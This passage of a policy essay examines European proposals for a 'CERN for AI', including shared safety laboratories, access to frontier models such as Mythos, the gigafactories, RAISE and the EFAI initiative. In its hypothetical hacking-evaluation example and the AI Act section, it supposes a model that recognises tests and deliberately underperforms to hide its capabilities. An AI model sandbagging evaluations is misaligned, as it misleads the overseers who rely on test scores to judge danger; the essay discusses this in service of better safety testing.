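Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where publication usually helps defenders more than attackers. Somebody finds a flaw, a programmer fixes it, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for very capable models, because developers often cannot find the cause of a model's bad behaviour and their fixes tend to be partial. Users may also refuse an update that removes an ability they like. The researchers called this conclusion tentative and accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm.

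They also agreed with part of LAION's argument. Open weights are useful for complex safety problems, since some abilities appear only after outsiders modify a model in ways its developer never tried. For these problems, they suggested giving approved researchers a restricted download or a special API with deeper access. A developer could also release small versions first and watch how people misuse them.

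LAION went too far in calling it impossible to understand a model through an API, because testers can learn a lot about a model's dangerous capabilities that way. It was right about interpretability research, which usually requires access to the weights. Researchers can be given the weights without publishing them, but then someone has to choose the researchers, and in practice the company often does. The advantage of open weights is that critics don't have to stay on good terms with the developer to study the model. A public laboratory could reasonably adopt graded release rules like the Centre for Future Generations' and give vetted researchers, as well as approved companies, access to the riskier models.

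### A laboratory that borrows its models

A few months after LAION's petition, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an AI Safety Project. It would have a large amount of computing power, its own engineers and some of the world's best researchers, and would study frontier models that companies agreed to supply. A separate institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop frontier AI. Several contributors to the paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models the Project would have needed.

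The Project would follow the example of CERN and of ITER, the international fusion reactor. Its staff would test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make models more reliable, and find ways to protect models in use. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to widen later so that other countries would accept its findings. They gave no figures for funding, staff or computing.

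The economic case for the Project is that safety research is a public good. A company that discovers how to make models more reliable pays the full cost of the research but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public, so companies probably do too little of it. A joint laboratory could make up the shortfall. Because it would not train the strongest models, it would also be less likely than a frontier laboratory to speed up the race between developers.

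Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own idea. The first was that if the Project hired safety researchers from AI companies, fewer people with the right expertise would be present when those companies trained their next models. A company might even treat the Project as a reason to cut its own safety work. They suggested that researchers could hold posts at both places. This would keep some expertise inside the companies, but a researcher who found a fault in the company's model would be in an awkward position.

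Ho and colleagues also worried about theft and the spread of dangerous knowledge. Staff with enough access might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn how to rebuild it. Some of the research, like the interpretability tool in the earlier example, would be dual-use, meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. They proposed restricting membership, dividing sensitive information between teams and reviewing research internally. Restricted membership would make the Project safer, but it conflicts with the hope that many countries would join and trust the results.

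The paper leaves open whether the Project would be the best way to do safety research. Its summary of what international bodies could contribute to safe AI lists common standards as a "yes" and joint safety research as only a "maybe".

Elliot Jones examined a similar laboratory in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024) for Chatham House, the London policy institute. He thought the laboratory would need companies' training data as well as their models. With both, it could compare models from several companies, which no company can easily do with its rivals' models. It could also produce public tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to pay for.

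Jones had a broader view of safety than Ho and colleagues. He wanted the laboratory to study the full range of harms, and warned that some become apparent only when people use a model for a particular purpose. A test of a general-purpose model might not reveal, for instance, that nurses trust its advice too much at the end of a long shift. This is a good reason to keep regulators and hospitals involved, but laboratory tests are still needed.

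He also worried that large companies might capture the laboratory, and suggested that CERN's system of one vote per member state could help prevent this. That would be only a partial defence, because voting rules can stop one country from dominating the others, but a company's power over a safety laboratory would come from its ability to withdraw the model, which no council vote could take away.

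### Testing someone else's model

Suppose a safety laboratory wants to know how well a company's unreleased model can break into computers. It builds 100 practice networks with known weaknesses and tells the model to attack them. Through the ordinary API, the model breaks into 12 networks, fails on 38 and refuses to attack the other 50. The refusals show that the safeguards often work, but the laboratory still doesn't know what the model could do without them.

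The company then provides a version that it has not trained to refuse, which breaks into 35 networks. The laboratory has permission to train this version further and does so on worked solutions from other networks, which raises the score to 55. Someone who stole the weights could do much the same, so 55 is a better guide to the danger than 12.

One researcher suspects that the model recognises the practice networks as a test and deliberately underperforms. To check, she needs to look for signs of this inside the model. Ho and colleagues noted that interpretability research requires access to a model's weights but may not require the newest model, so she can develop her method on an older one. She still has to test the finished method on the new model, perhaps on the company's premises and under its supervision.

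This work needs far less computing power than training a model. Fifty attempts on each network, using eight chips for two hours per attempt, would take 80,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the training run in the earlier example. Research into new training methods would need much more, but a laboratory without a frontier model could still do a lot of useful testing on a modest number of chips.

If the company refused access, the laboratory could still study open models, train small ones and improve its practice networks. Once the company put the model on sale, the laboratory could buy access like any other customer and get the score of 12. But it could not measure the danger before release, train the model further or check the company's own figures. Studying older models might not help if the hacking ability was new.

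A company could also agree at first and withdraw later, or insist on approving what the laboratory publishes. This would pressure the laboratory to soften its report, since the company might respond to a harsh one by refusing access to its next model.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European authorities had a similar problem in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered better than most people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so they could fix their systems first. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes an inner circle of 12 companies, all American, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

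The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had tried Mythos and published its evaluation within about a week of the announcement. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic but not tested the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said the real effect of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details.

El Heraldo's *La UE presiona a Anthropic para acceder a Mythos* reports that by May the Commission had met Anthropic four times without being able to arrange a test of Mythos, although OpenAI had let it try a version of GPT-5.5. Bart Groothuis, a liberal member of the European Parliament, blamed the EU's failure to invest in the computing needed to analyse such a model. More computing would have helped with the analysis, but only once the EU had access to the model.

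In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. It had told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share the model, as Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports. The offer became uncertain in June. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A day later, Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the Commission objected to the American export controls.

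The White House later eased the restrictions, and the Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) notes that ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source, the British institute did not get it either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original model.

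ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, and a well-known safety laboratory might have done better in the negotiations, as the British institute did at first. But the AI Safety Project would have relied on the same kind of agreement. The Mythos case raises another problem, which Ho and colleagues did not discuss. A company may be willing to share a model but unable to because its government objects.

The EU also has a legal route. In May, officials indicated that from August 2026 the AI Office would be able to demand access to such models, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Critics quoted by El Heraldo complained that the Commission would have barely two weeks after a company decided to sell a model in Europe. Two weeks is very little time for an experiment like the one with the 100 networks, and the period might never begin if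 a company kept its model off the European market. The Commission credited the September agreement to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds more like negotiation than a legal demand. A safety laboratory would be in a stronger position if it could test models on the AI Office's behalf, although European law could not release an American company from American export controls.

### Joint development with safety first

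Another way to get access is to bring the companies into the project. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has been involved in several versions of this idea. He contributed to Ho and colleagues' paper and to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists four possible purposes for a CERN for AI. One is a "CERN for AI Safety" to improve people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Its one-sentence description includes no budget, staff or plan for access to models.

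The 2024 paper has much more on a joint frontier laboratory. If every additional developer of frontier models brings large risks of accidents and theft, protecting one shared project might be cheaper than protecting many. A member country with serious concerns could ask for a temporary halt before the next phase. This is the beginning of a stopping rule, but it doesn't specify how many countries would have to agree or what would count as a serious concern. The paper also notes that separate laboratories might make faster progress on safety by trying different methods, and that a single laboratory could fall under the control of an oppressive government.

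In his later plan for a CERN for AI, Brundage arranged the work in four steps:

1. Companies and countries would develop chips and data centres secure enough to keep model weights from the most capable states.
2. They would pool their safety research and agree on how to develop stronger models safely.
3. They would combine computing, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
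4. They would distribute the benefits around the world, partly by sharing weaker versions of the model.

The first step of Brundage's plan requires Level 5 on RAND's security scale, one level above the highest in the Centre for Future Generations' design. In the second step, companies would try to break each other's models, and outside scientists would study the most capable ones on site or through special interfaces. The members would also ask the public how much risk to accept, for example whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of AI.

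Companies would join gradually. One might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Pledges could also take effect only once enough companies and countries had signed. This approach is more practical than asking rivals to merge all at once, and it would give safety researchers access to models without a separate agreement for each one.

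Brundage relied on the order of the steps to protect safety and did not reserve a share of the budget for it. In principle this is a stronger safeguard than a quota, because the members would have to prepare before they pooled their most powerful technology. But he expected the steps to overlap, and companies would continue to improve their own models during the first two. He did not specify who would decide that the safety work was good enough to begin the third step. If the members had not solved safety in time, they could slow down, but only while they stayed ahead of developers outside the project.

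Such a project would also be very large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar partnership between the United States and its allies, envisages tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, more than ten times that of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory.

### Who took up the safety designs

None of these designs was for Europe alone. LAION's came closest. LAION, a German association, named the EU first among its intended partners, but it also addressed its petition to the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Open Future, which supports open digital resources, presented the petition as a European mission. Brundage wanted the United States to lead his project and had in mind only "some kind of partnership" with the EU. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argued that research into AI's risks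 belongs with an international body.

Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledged Brundage's help with the blueprint from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, and he thanked Max Reddel, who worked on the blueprint, for commenting on Brundage's plan. But the Centre did not adopt a safety-only design.

No leading EU politician appears to have campaigned for a laboratory devoted only to safety. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, called for a CERN for AI, but he wanted it in "the most competitive AI region of Europe", according to Science|Business' *Call for a 'CERN for AI' as Parliament hears warnings*.

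Interest in safety was greater in Britain. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's institute, had argued for an international laboratory where researchers could work on safer AI without a profit motive. In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought a planned British taskforce might grow into a joint effort by several countries. The taskforce instead became the national institute that later tested Mythos. Europe's best-known public laboratory for testing frontier models is therefore outside the EU and belongs to one country.

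*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research, and that governments should first agree on red lines for AI. The Mythos case gives this view some support, because the EU lacked the power to get the model. But governments cannot enforce a red line on hacking without a reliable way to measure a model's hacking ability, and a test that gives a score of 12 when the true figure is 55 would let a dangerous model through.

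## The Commission's gigafactories and RAISE, and the demand for a treaty organisation

The European Commission has compared two quite different plans to CERN. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council in which Europe would pool its resources as it does at CERN. Seven months later, in Paris, she made the same comparison for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training advanced models. The research council has since become RAISE, a scheme that helps scientists use AI, and the gigafactories are now by far the larger plan.

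### What von der Leyen wanted to copy

According to the official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen admired CERN for having the world's largest particle accelerator and for letting some of the best scientists in the world work together. In her comparison, the gigafactories would take the place of the accelerator, and researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would "join forces" around them. She did not mention CERN's treaty, Council or member contributions, so she was comparing the gigafactories to CERN's equipment and users rather than to CERN as an institution.

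Von der Leyen said little about safety in the speech. She said that AI had to be safe and that this was the purpose of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which replaces 27 possible sets of national rules with one. She then promised to cut red tape. She also promised companies a "safe space" to pool their data.

The money came under InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the programme included a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. This was about four times as many as in the AI factories, the smaller public computing centres that the EU was already setting up. Von der Leyen called the programme a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", although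 CERN's own budget is public. The Commission also repeated its promise of a research council, in a single sentence near the end of the announcement.

Interest was strong at first. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had expected four or five. The planned number of gigafactories later rose from four to seven.

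### How a gigafactory would work

In January 2026 the EU extended the mandate of EuroHPC, its joint undertaking for supercomputers, to cover gigafactories. The selection procedure opened on 30 July. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), an industry-led consortium would build, own and run each site. The EU and national governments would commit in advance to buying some of the computing time for five years.

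EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and the participating governments must together spend at least as much as the EU. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building and the electricity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this arrangement as "public money as guaranteed demand". Investors are more willing to finance a data centre that already has a reliable customer.

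The call has two sizes of gigafactory:

| | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at the start | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Later EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

EuroHPC JU counts the chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, so a site with newer, faster chips would need fewer.

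The EU has firmly committed €1 billion across all seven sites. It could add up to €4 billion later, but that depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and the EU would also have to set up a successor to EuroHPC JU. With matching national funds, the public total could reach €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract at least €20 billion in private investment.

If the later money never came and the consortia did not expand on their own, the seven sites might stop at a total of about 220,000 chips instead of 600,000. A medium gigafactory would then be barely larger than JUPITER, a German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU rates at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. Even at full size, the seven sites' minimum power for computing equipment totals only 930 megawatts. Colossus 2, an American data centre, had about that much on one site in September 2026.

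The public customers would get much less than a whole gigafactory. At an average price of €2 per GPU-hour, for example, the firm public money for one large site (€400 million over five years) would buy 40 million GPU-hours a year, about a ninth of what 40,000 chips can supply. EuroHPC JU wants 60% of its time on the large sites to go to tools for building and training models, enough in this example for about three of the 30-day training runs described earlier. The other 40% would go to ready-made AI services, mainly for small companies and public administrations.

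A team that needed thousands of chips at once might also have to wait, because the consortium only has to make its best efforts to give public users one undivided block of chips for a very large training run. It can sell the rest of its capacity, which is most of the total, to other customers, including large foreign cloud companies. In the terms used at the start, a gigafactory is therefore a shared computer.

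### Delays to the call

Consortia originally had until 12 November 2026 to submit bids. In October, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had not received any, according to sources cited by Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids by October was not strong evidence of trouble.

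On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, giving bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that it then gave bidders for the large sites until 30 December to prepare their proposals. EuroHPC JU had not yet selected any gigafactories when seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December.

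National funding is a large part of the problem. Eighteen of the 27 member states pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico. That would match the EU's first €1 billion but not the full €5 billion. The Dutch government wrote in March that it had no room in its budget for the commitment. Other countries preferred to spend on the smaller AI centres they had already planned.

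Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but noted that national parliaments had to vote on the money, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build one of the sites, said in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional.

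Lupa.cz also reports that the planned public investment has halved from €20 billion to €10 billion. The comparison may overstate the cut, because the original €20 billion fund was supposed to use EU money to attract other investors and so was never purely public.

### Complying with the AI Act and researching safety

The gigafactories have safety requirements. Consortia must comply with the AI Act and EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity, and Agence Europe reports that the technology is supposed to meet European standards on "data protection, safety, security, and ethics". The ready-made services include guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers) and tools for checking whether a system complies with the AI Act.

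Those are duties and products, not research. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer will often be a customer of the gigafactory rather than its owner. The duties also mostly require developers to apply the best methods available, whereas safety research has to invent better ones.

Suppose a company uses a gigafactory to train a model that deliberately underperforms on hacking tests, like the one in the earlier example. The company could run the accepted tests and report the low score in good faith. It might have met every legal requirement, but the score would understate the model's hacking ability. Developing a reliable way to detect this could take years of research and many GPU-hours on models that nobody will sell.

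None of the eight technical criteria EuroHPC JU uses to score bids gives points for safety research. The criteria are worth 100 points in total, with up to 15 for performance in training and running models and 10 for sustainability. Another 15 are for service, security and trustworthiness, but the details are mainly about user support, cybersecurity and keeping operations under European control.

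EuroHPC JU plans a Public Governance Body, which would monitor what kinds of users each site has and approve changes to its ownership or purpose. Sites would also need the body's approval before giving access to foreign customers that raise security concerns. This could improve safety by keeping hostile buyers away from the chips. However, these powers concern who uses the computers, so they would not help much if an approved European company trained a model that turned out to be dangerous.

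### RAISE

The Commission announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 and began the pilot that November. RAISE is meant to pool computing, data, training and research funding for scientists who use AI. Much of its money comes through grant competitions in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

In October 2026, the Commission added a way for companies and foundations to contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Donors can offer computing, models, software licences, data or fellowships, and must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests. The Commission will review the pledges every year, but a review does little to stop a company from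 withdrawing its support. A scientist who builds a project on a donated model might lose access to the model halfway through.

CERN itself is a partner in RAISE rather than the template for it. It is working with Mistral, a French AI company, on what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics.

The Commission's main contribution to safety through RAISE has been the most extensive revision yet of its guidelines on using generative AI responsibly and transparently in research. Such guidelines might stop a biologist from publishing references that a chatbot invented, but they don't fund research into whether the chatbot could help to make a pathogen.

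The Centre for Future Generations had hoped for much more from RAISE. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* proposed making RAISE the research hub of the Centre's CERN for AI. RAISE would initially have spent a substantial part of its resources on making AI trustworthy, then moved towards applications as that research succeeded. The Centre suggested studying, for example, whether AI systems accurately report their own reasoning, and what can go wrong when several of them interact. It also claimed that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, compared with 50–90% in other industries, though that comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

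To address the lack of computing, the proposal would have made RAISE the main user of the public share of the gigafactories. Its researchers could have started on the smaller AI factories or on rented chips while they waited for the gigafactories. This would have combined the Commission's two CERN-like plans into something much closer to a laboratory. So far, the Commission has launched a looser scheme of grants, pledges and online platforms.

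### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission's most direct attempt at a frontier model is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition it launched in February 2026. It asked European developers to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters and offered the winner a share of EuroHPC's computing power. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as Pala (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency. EUROPA will build an openly available model that works in all 24 official EU languages.

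Virkkunen said that the project would show that Europe "can match the best". The number of parameters is weak evidence of that. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the models that EuroHPC JU uses to measure the speed of gigafactories, already had 405 billion parameters in 2024. A model's abilities also depend on its training data, the amount of computing and the skill of the developers.

EUROPA might still be more useful for safety research than RAISE or the gigafactories. If the consortium publishes the weights, outside researchers could study a large European model, as LAION wanted in 2023. The consortium could not recall the weights once they were published, so it should test the model first and agree beforehand on which results would prevent publication. The AI Act can require testing, but the competition's stated goals were size, languages and openness, and none gives the developers a reason to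 pay for safety research beyond their legal duties.

### A different use of the name

In early 2026, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders, accused the Commission of "playing with words" by taking a name that researchers had used for years and attaching it to something else. They described the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the AI-in-science programme as largely a bundle of research calls.

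They argue that Europe faces much the same problem as it did before CERN was founded, when many of its best scientists were leaving for the United States. They point out that European scientists now work in practically all the leading American AI companies, and they want a treaty-based research centre to bring talent together in Europe, as CERN did for physics.

The gigafactories fall short on the features that Hoos and Irgens consider essential to CERN. They rest on an EU regulation rather than a treaty, and most of the money is supposed to come from industry. A business consortium would run each gigafactory, whereas each CERN member state sends a scientific and a political delegate to the CERN Council. CERN has long-term funding, but most of the EU's money for the gigafactories depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted. Researchers would use the seven sites mostly as customers,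 so there would be no permanent community like the one around CERN's accelerators.

Hoos and Irgens are right about the name, but the Commission may still have chosen the right thing to build. Researchers need chips, and CLAIRE, their association, asked for a "Google-scale" computing centre in 2018. CLAIRE also has an interest in the matter because it has campaigned for a central hub from the beginning. CESAER notes that their article draws on a report CLAIRE published in December 2025.

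A treaty laboratory would not automatically do more for safety either. Its advocates argue mainly from talent and technological independence, and it could spend its whole budget on catching up with American companies. But a treaty would be a good way to protect safety research. CERN's founders wrote a ban on military work into its Convention, and the founders of an AI laboratory could write in a duty to study and test dangerous abilities. A director could not then openly drop that work to meet a deadline.

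A year earlier, a Commission spokeswoman had told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply any role for Switzerland, where CERN is based. She said the plan was normally "aimed at EU countries" (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*).

The Swiss government did not push hard to get one. Its communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting a site, though it was generally open to such collaborations. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, thought politics would decide it. Swiss universities had just regained access to Horizon Europe after a dispute with the EU, and he worried that the EU might treat AI as a strategic field and exclude outsiders, as it already did with some cybersecurity projects. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful because the EU had not yet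 chosen any locations.

Under the 2026 call, companies from any OECD country, including Switzerland, can join a consortium. But the site, its host organisation and the coordinator must all be in the EU, and the coordinator must also be under European control. A Swiss company could therefore help to build a gigafactory in Germany, but could not lead the project or put the computers in Geneva.

### Parisi's manifesto

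Giorgio Parisi, an Italian physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, has signed a manifesto for a CERN for AI that is much closer to the original CERN. Italy's Democratic Party has adopted the idea. Stefania Bonaldi, who is responsible for innovation in the party, set out its version in Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi*. She wants a large, independent European centre for public research, with permanent funding and growing computing power. It would train and attract scientists and work with start-ups and industry.

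The participating countries would provide the money. Bonaldi imagines a membership close to the EU's, but she would also accept an agreement between individual states, including non-members such as the UK and Switzerland. This would avoid waiting for all 27 EU governments and would let Switzerland take part fully, which the gigafactory call does not. She said Parisi's ideas on funding and governance still needed more work, and she did not set out voting rules or each country's share.

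Bonaldi's party estimates a cost of €700 million to €1 billion a year at first. This is similar to what CLAIRE had in mind in 2018 and at most a tenth of the average annual cost of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. It could pay for a good research institute, but not a frontier laboratory. If the proposed centre spent €300 million a year on computing at €2 per GPU-hour, it would get 150 million GPU-hours, enough for about 20 of the 30-day training runs. Over five years, the upper estimate comes to €5 billion, the same amount governments would need to put in to match the EU's full contribution to the gigafactories. The cost alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the idea.

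Bonaldi wants scientific research with safety and ethics at the centre ("sicurezza ed etica al centro"). *Sicurezza* means both safety and security, so she could mean research on controlling AI, protection against hackers, or both. She also argued that responsibility, safety and ethics need not slow development and could become part of Europe's leadership. This is fine as a general attitude, but like most of the earlier European proposals, it has no budget share for safety, no testing programme and no rule for stopping.

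Bonaldi supports an Italian bid for a gigafactory and does not see the centre as a replacement for the gigafactories. She thinks a national AI site could become part of the future European centre. A treaty laboratory could reasonably rent most of its chips from a gigafactory and spend more of its money on people.

### The case for the quicker route

The Commission's approach has considerable advantages, starting with speed. If governments had begun work on an AI treaty when von der Leyen spoke in Paris and moved at CERN's pace, they would have had a legal body in September 2027, which would still have needed staff and computers. The EU changed EuroHPC's rules within a year of the speech. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), sites are expected to be operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so the first might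 open in 2028 despite the delays.

The public also takes on much less financial risk. Companies pay for the construction, and public payments begin only once a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. If a consortium runs over budget, its investors should bear most of the loss. A treaty laboratory that bought tens of thousands of chips would have to cover any overruns itself, and would own the chips as they went out of date.

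Seven sites in at least seven countries are easier for governments to agree on than one. EuroHPC JU says governments do not take part in evaluating the bids, which should limit the bargaining over locations. The postponements are embarrassing for a plan that depends on speed, but they don't show that a treaty would be faster. National budgets caused the latest delay to the medium sites, and a laboratory with purely public funding would need even more money from those budgets.

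The strongest reply from supporters of a treaty is that the Commission originally promised to bring researchers together, but what it has found is a quick way to get computers. Computers are easier to add later than a respected institution, which may need decades to build trust and expertise. This objection is serious for anyone who mainly wants a laboratory, but it matters less if the gigafactories are a first step and governments later create an institution to use them.

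Safety research does not have to wait for a treaty either. The EU and national governments could reserve part of the computing time they buy for independent safety teams. In the earlier example, at €2 per GPU-hour, a tenth of the public time at one large site would be 4 million GPU-hours a year, enough to repeat the test on 100 practice networks 50 times. The EU and governments would also need to negotiate access to the models and pay researchers to run the tests, and the gigafactory contracts are not designed for either.

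## The seven-country European Future AI Initiative

The gigafactories would supply computers but would not employ researchers to use them. In October 2025 the European Commission announced the European Frontier AI Initiative, which would employ such researchers, as part of its Apply AI Strategy. France, Germany and the Commission presented it at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November. Seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, and it almost certainly grew out of the Frontier initiative.

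### The promise of more reliable models

In the original announcement, quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, the partners said they wanted to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". They wanted these models to be "more reliable" as well as "more capable", and hoped they would be better aligned with European values and complement people's skills.

A non-profit funded by public and private money would do the work. The partners promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, with competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computing and unique data. It would hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". The launch was due in the first quarter of 2026.

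The initiative's promise of reliability was its most useful part for safety. It gave the laboratory a reason to study why models fail, which most of the earlier proposals had addressed only with general language about trust. But reliability covers only part of safety research, because a model that reliably follows instructions will also follow instructions from an attacker.

### What the experts advised

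A call for experts was issued in the first quarter of 2026, but no laboratory was set up. *Expression of interest to participate in a European expert forum* (Sax, 2026) reproduces the Commission's statement of the objective, which was to improve the EU's "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in trustworthy frontier AI. This short version no longer mentions reliability, although "trustworthy" partly covers it.

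The European Commission sought senior people for the Expert Forum, particularly from AI developers, investors and industrial companies (*Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, 2026). The forum first met online on 23 April, for four and a half hours. On 15 July, the AI Office published a report with findings from more than 100 experts. With that many contributors, much of the detail probably came from their written statements.

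The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the advice. The experts thought the next one or two years could be decisive, and that computing and the energy to run it were the most urgent priorities for that period. They also wanted Europe to make it easier for companies to raise money, hire talent and know which data they may legally use for training.

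The experts' main security concern was Europe's access to models. They warned that companies outside the EU develop most frontier models, and that weaker models are an imperfect substitute. They recommended that the EU work out what it could use as leverage, such as the size of its market and its strong position in parts of the AI supply chain, and that it work with trusted partners that have the same problem.

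The AI Office's summary does not mention safety research. This is a little surprising, because the experts observed that within about three years AI had gone from struggling with basic tasks to "approaching the limits of what current tests can measure". That observation is a good reason to develop better tests, including tests for dangerous abilities, but in the summary it supports a call for speed. The AI Office might reply that it already handles safety under the AI Act and had asked the forum about something else. The report does not represent the Commission's official position.

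In July 2026, the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a database of government policies, listed "aligning safety and evaluation approaches" among the activities of the Frontier AI Initiative. Countries could compare their results more easily if they agreed on how to test models, but agreeing on existing tests would not produce new ones. Its entry for the initiative does not mention a safety laboratory.

### From Frontier to Future

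Neither the Commission nor the founding countries appear to have explained publicly how EFAI relates to the earlier initiative, but the evidence that they are the same project is fairly strong. Both plans have the same initials and the support of France, Germany and the Commission. Each combines public and private resources in a non-profit laboratory that will pass useful results on to companies.

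The research plans also match. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, an undated report by the regulatory news service MLex, describes the Frontier AI Initiative as planning a non-profit laboratory. Its early priorities included AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards; AI for machines such as robots; and "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change. World models are also among EFAI's announced themes.

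EFAI is probably the laboratory part of the Frontier AI Initiative, with five more countries and a new name. It does not seem to replace the whole initiative, because the AI Office has been using the old name for a wider policy effort that includes the Expert Forum. In July the Office was still promising updates on both.

The change from "Frontier" to "Future" fits the founders' new emphasis on research beyond large language models, though it could just be branding. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* still describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, but its resources make it look more like a research institute with some large computers.

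EFAI also departs somewhat from the experts' main advice. They thought private investment drives frontier AI and that Europe should begin by removing the obstacles to that investment. Only some of them recommended that governments also back a few risky projects like EFAI, including alternatives to current methods.

### Where the billion euros comes from

The founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the French president's office, these countries want a new institution because some research takes too long for venture capital but needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide.

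The Élysée values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years.

The private commitment includes computing time and help from engineers as well as cash, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The founders have not disclosed how much each company will give or how much cash the laboratory will receive. The amount of cash matters because the laboratory cannot pay safety researchers with AMD's computing time.

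Even if the companies paid everything in cash, their contribution would be €160 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations assumed an average cost of €500,000 per employee for its own design. At that rate, this would pay for 320 people and nothing else, compared with the 3,000 in the Centre's proposed laboratory. EFAI's private funding is also about a sixth of what CLAIRE had in mind in 2018, when computing was a much smaller expense.

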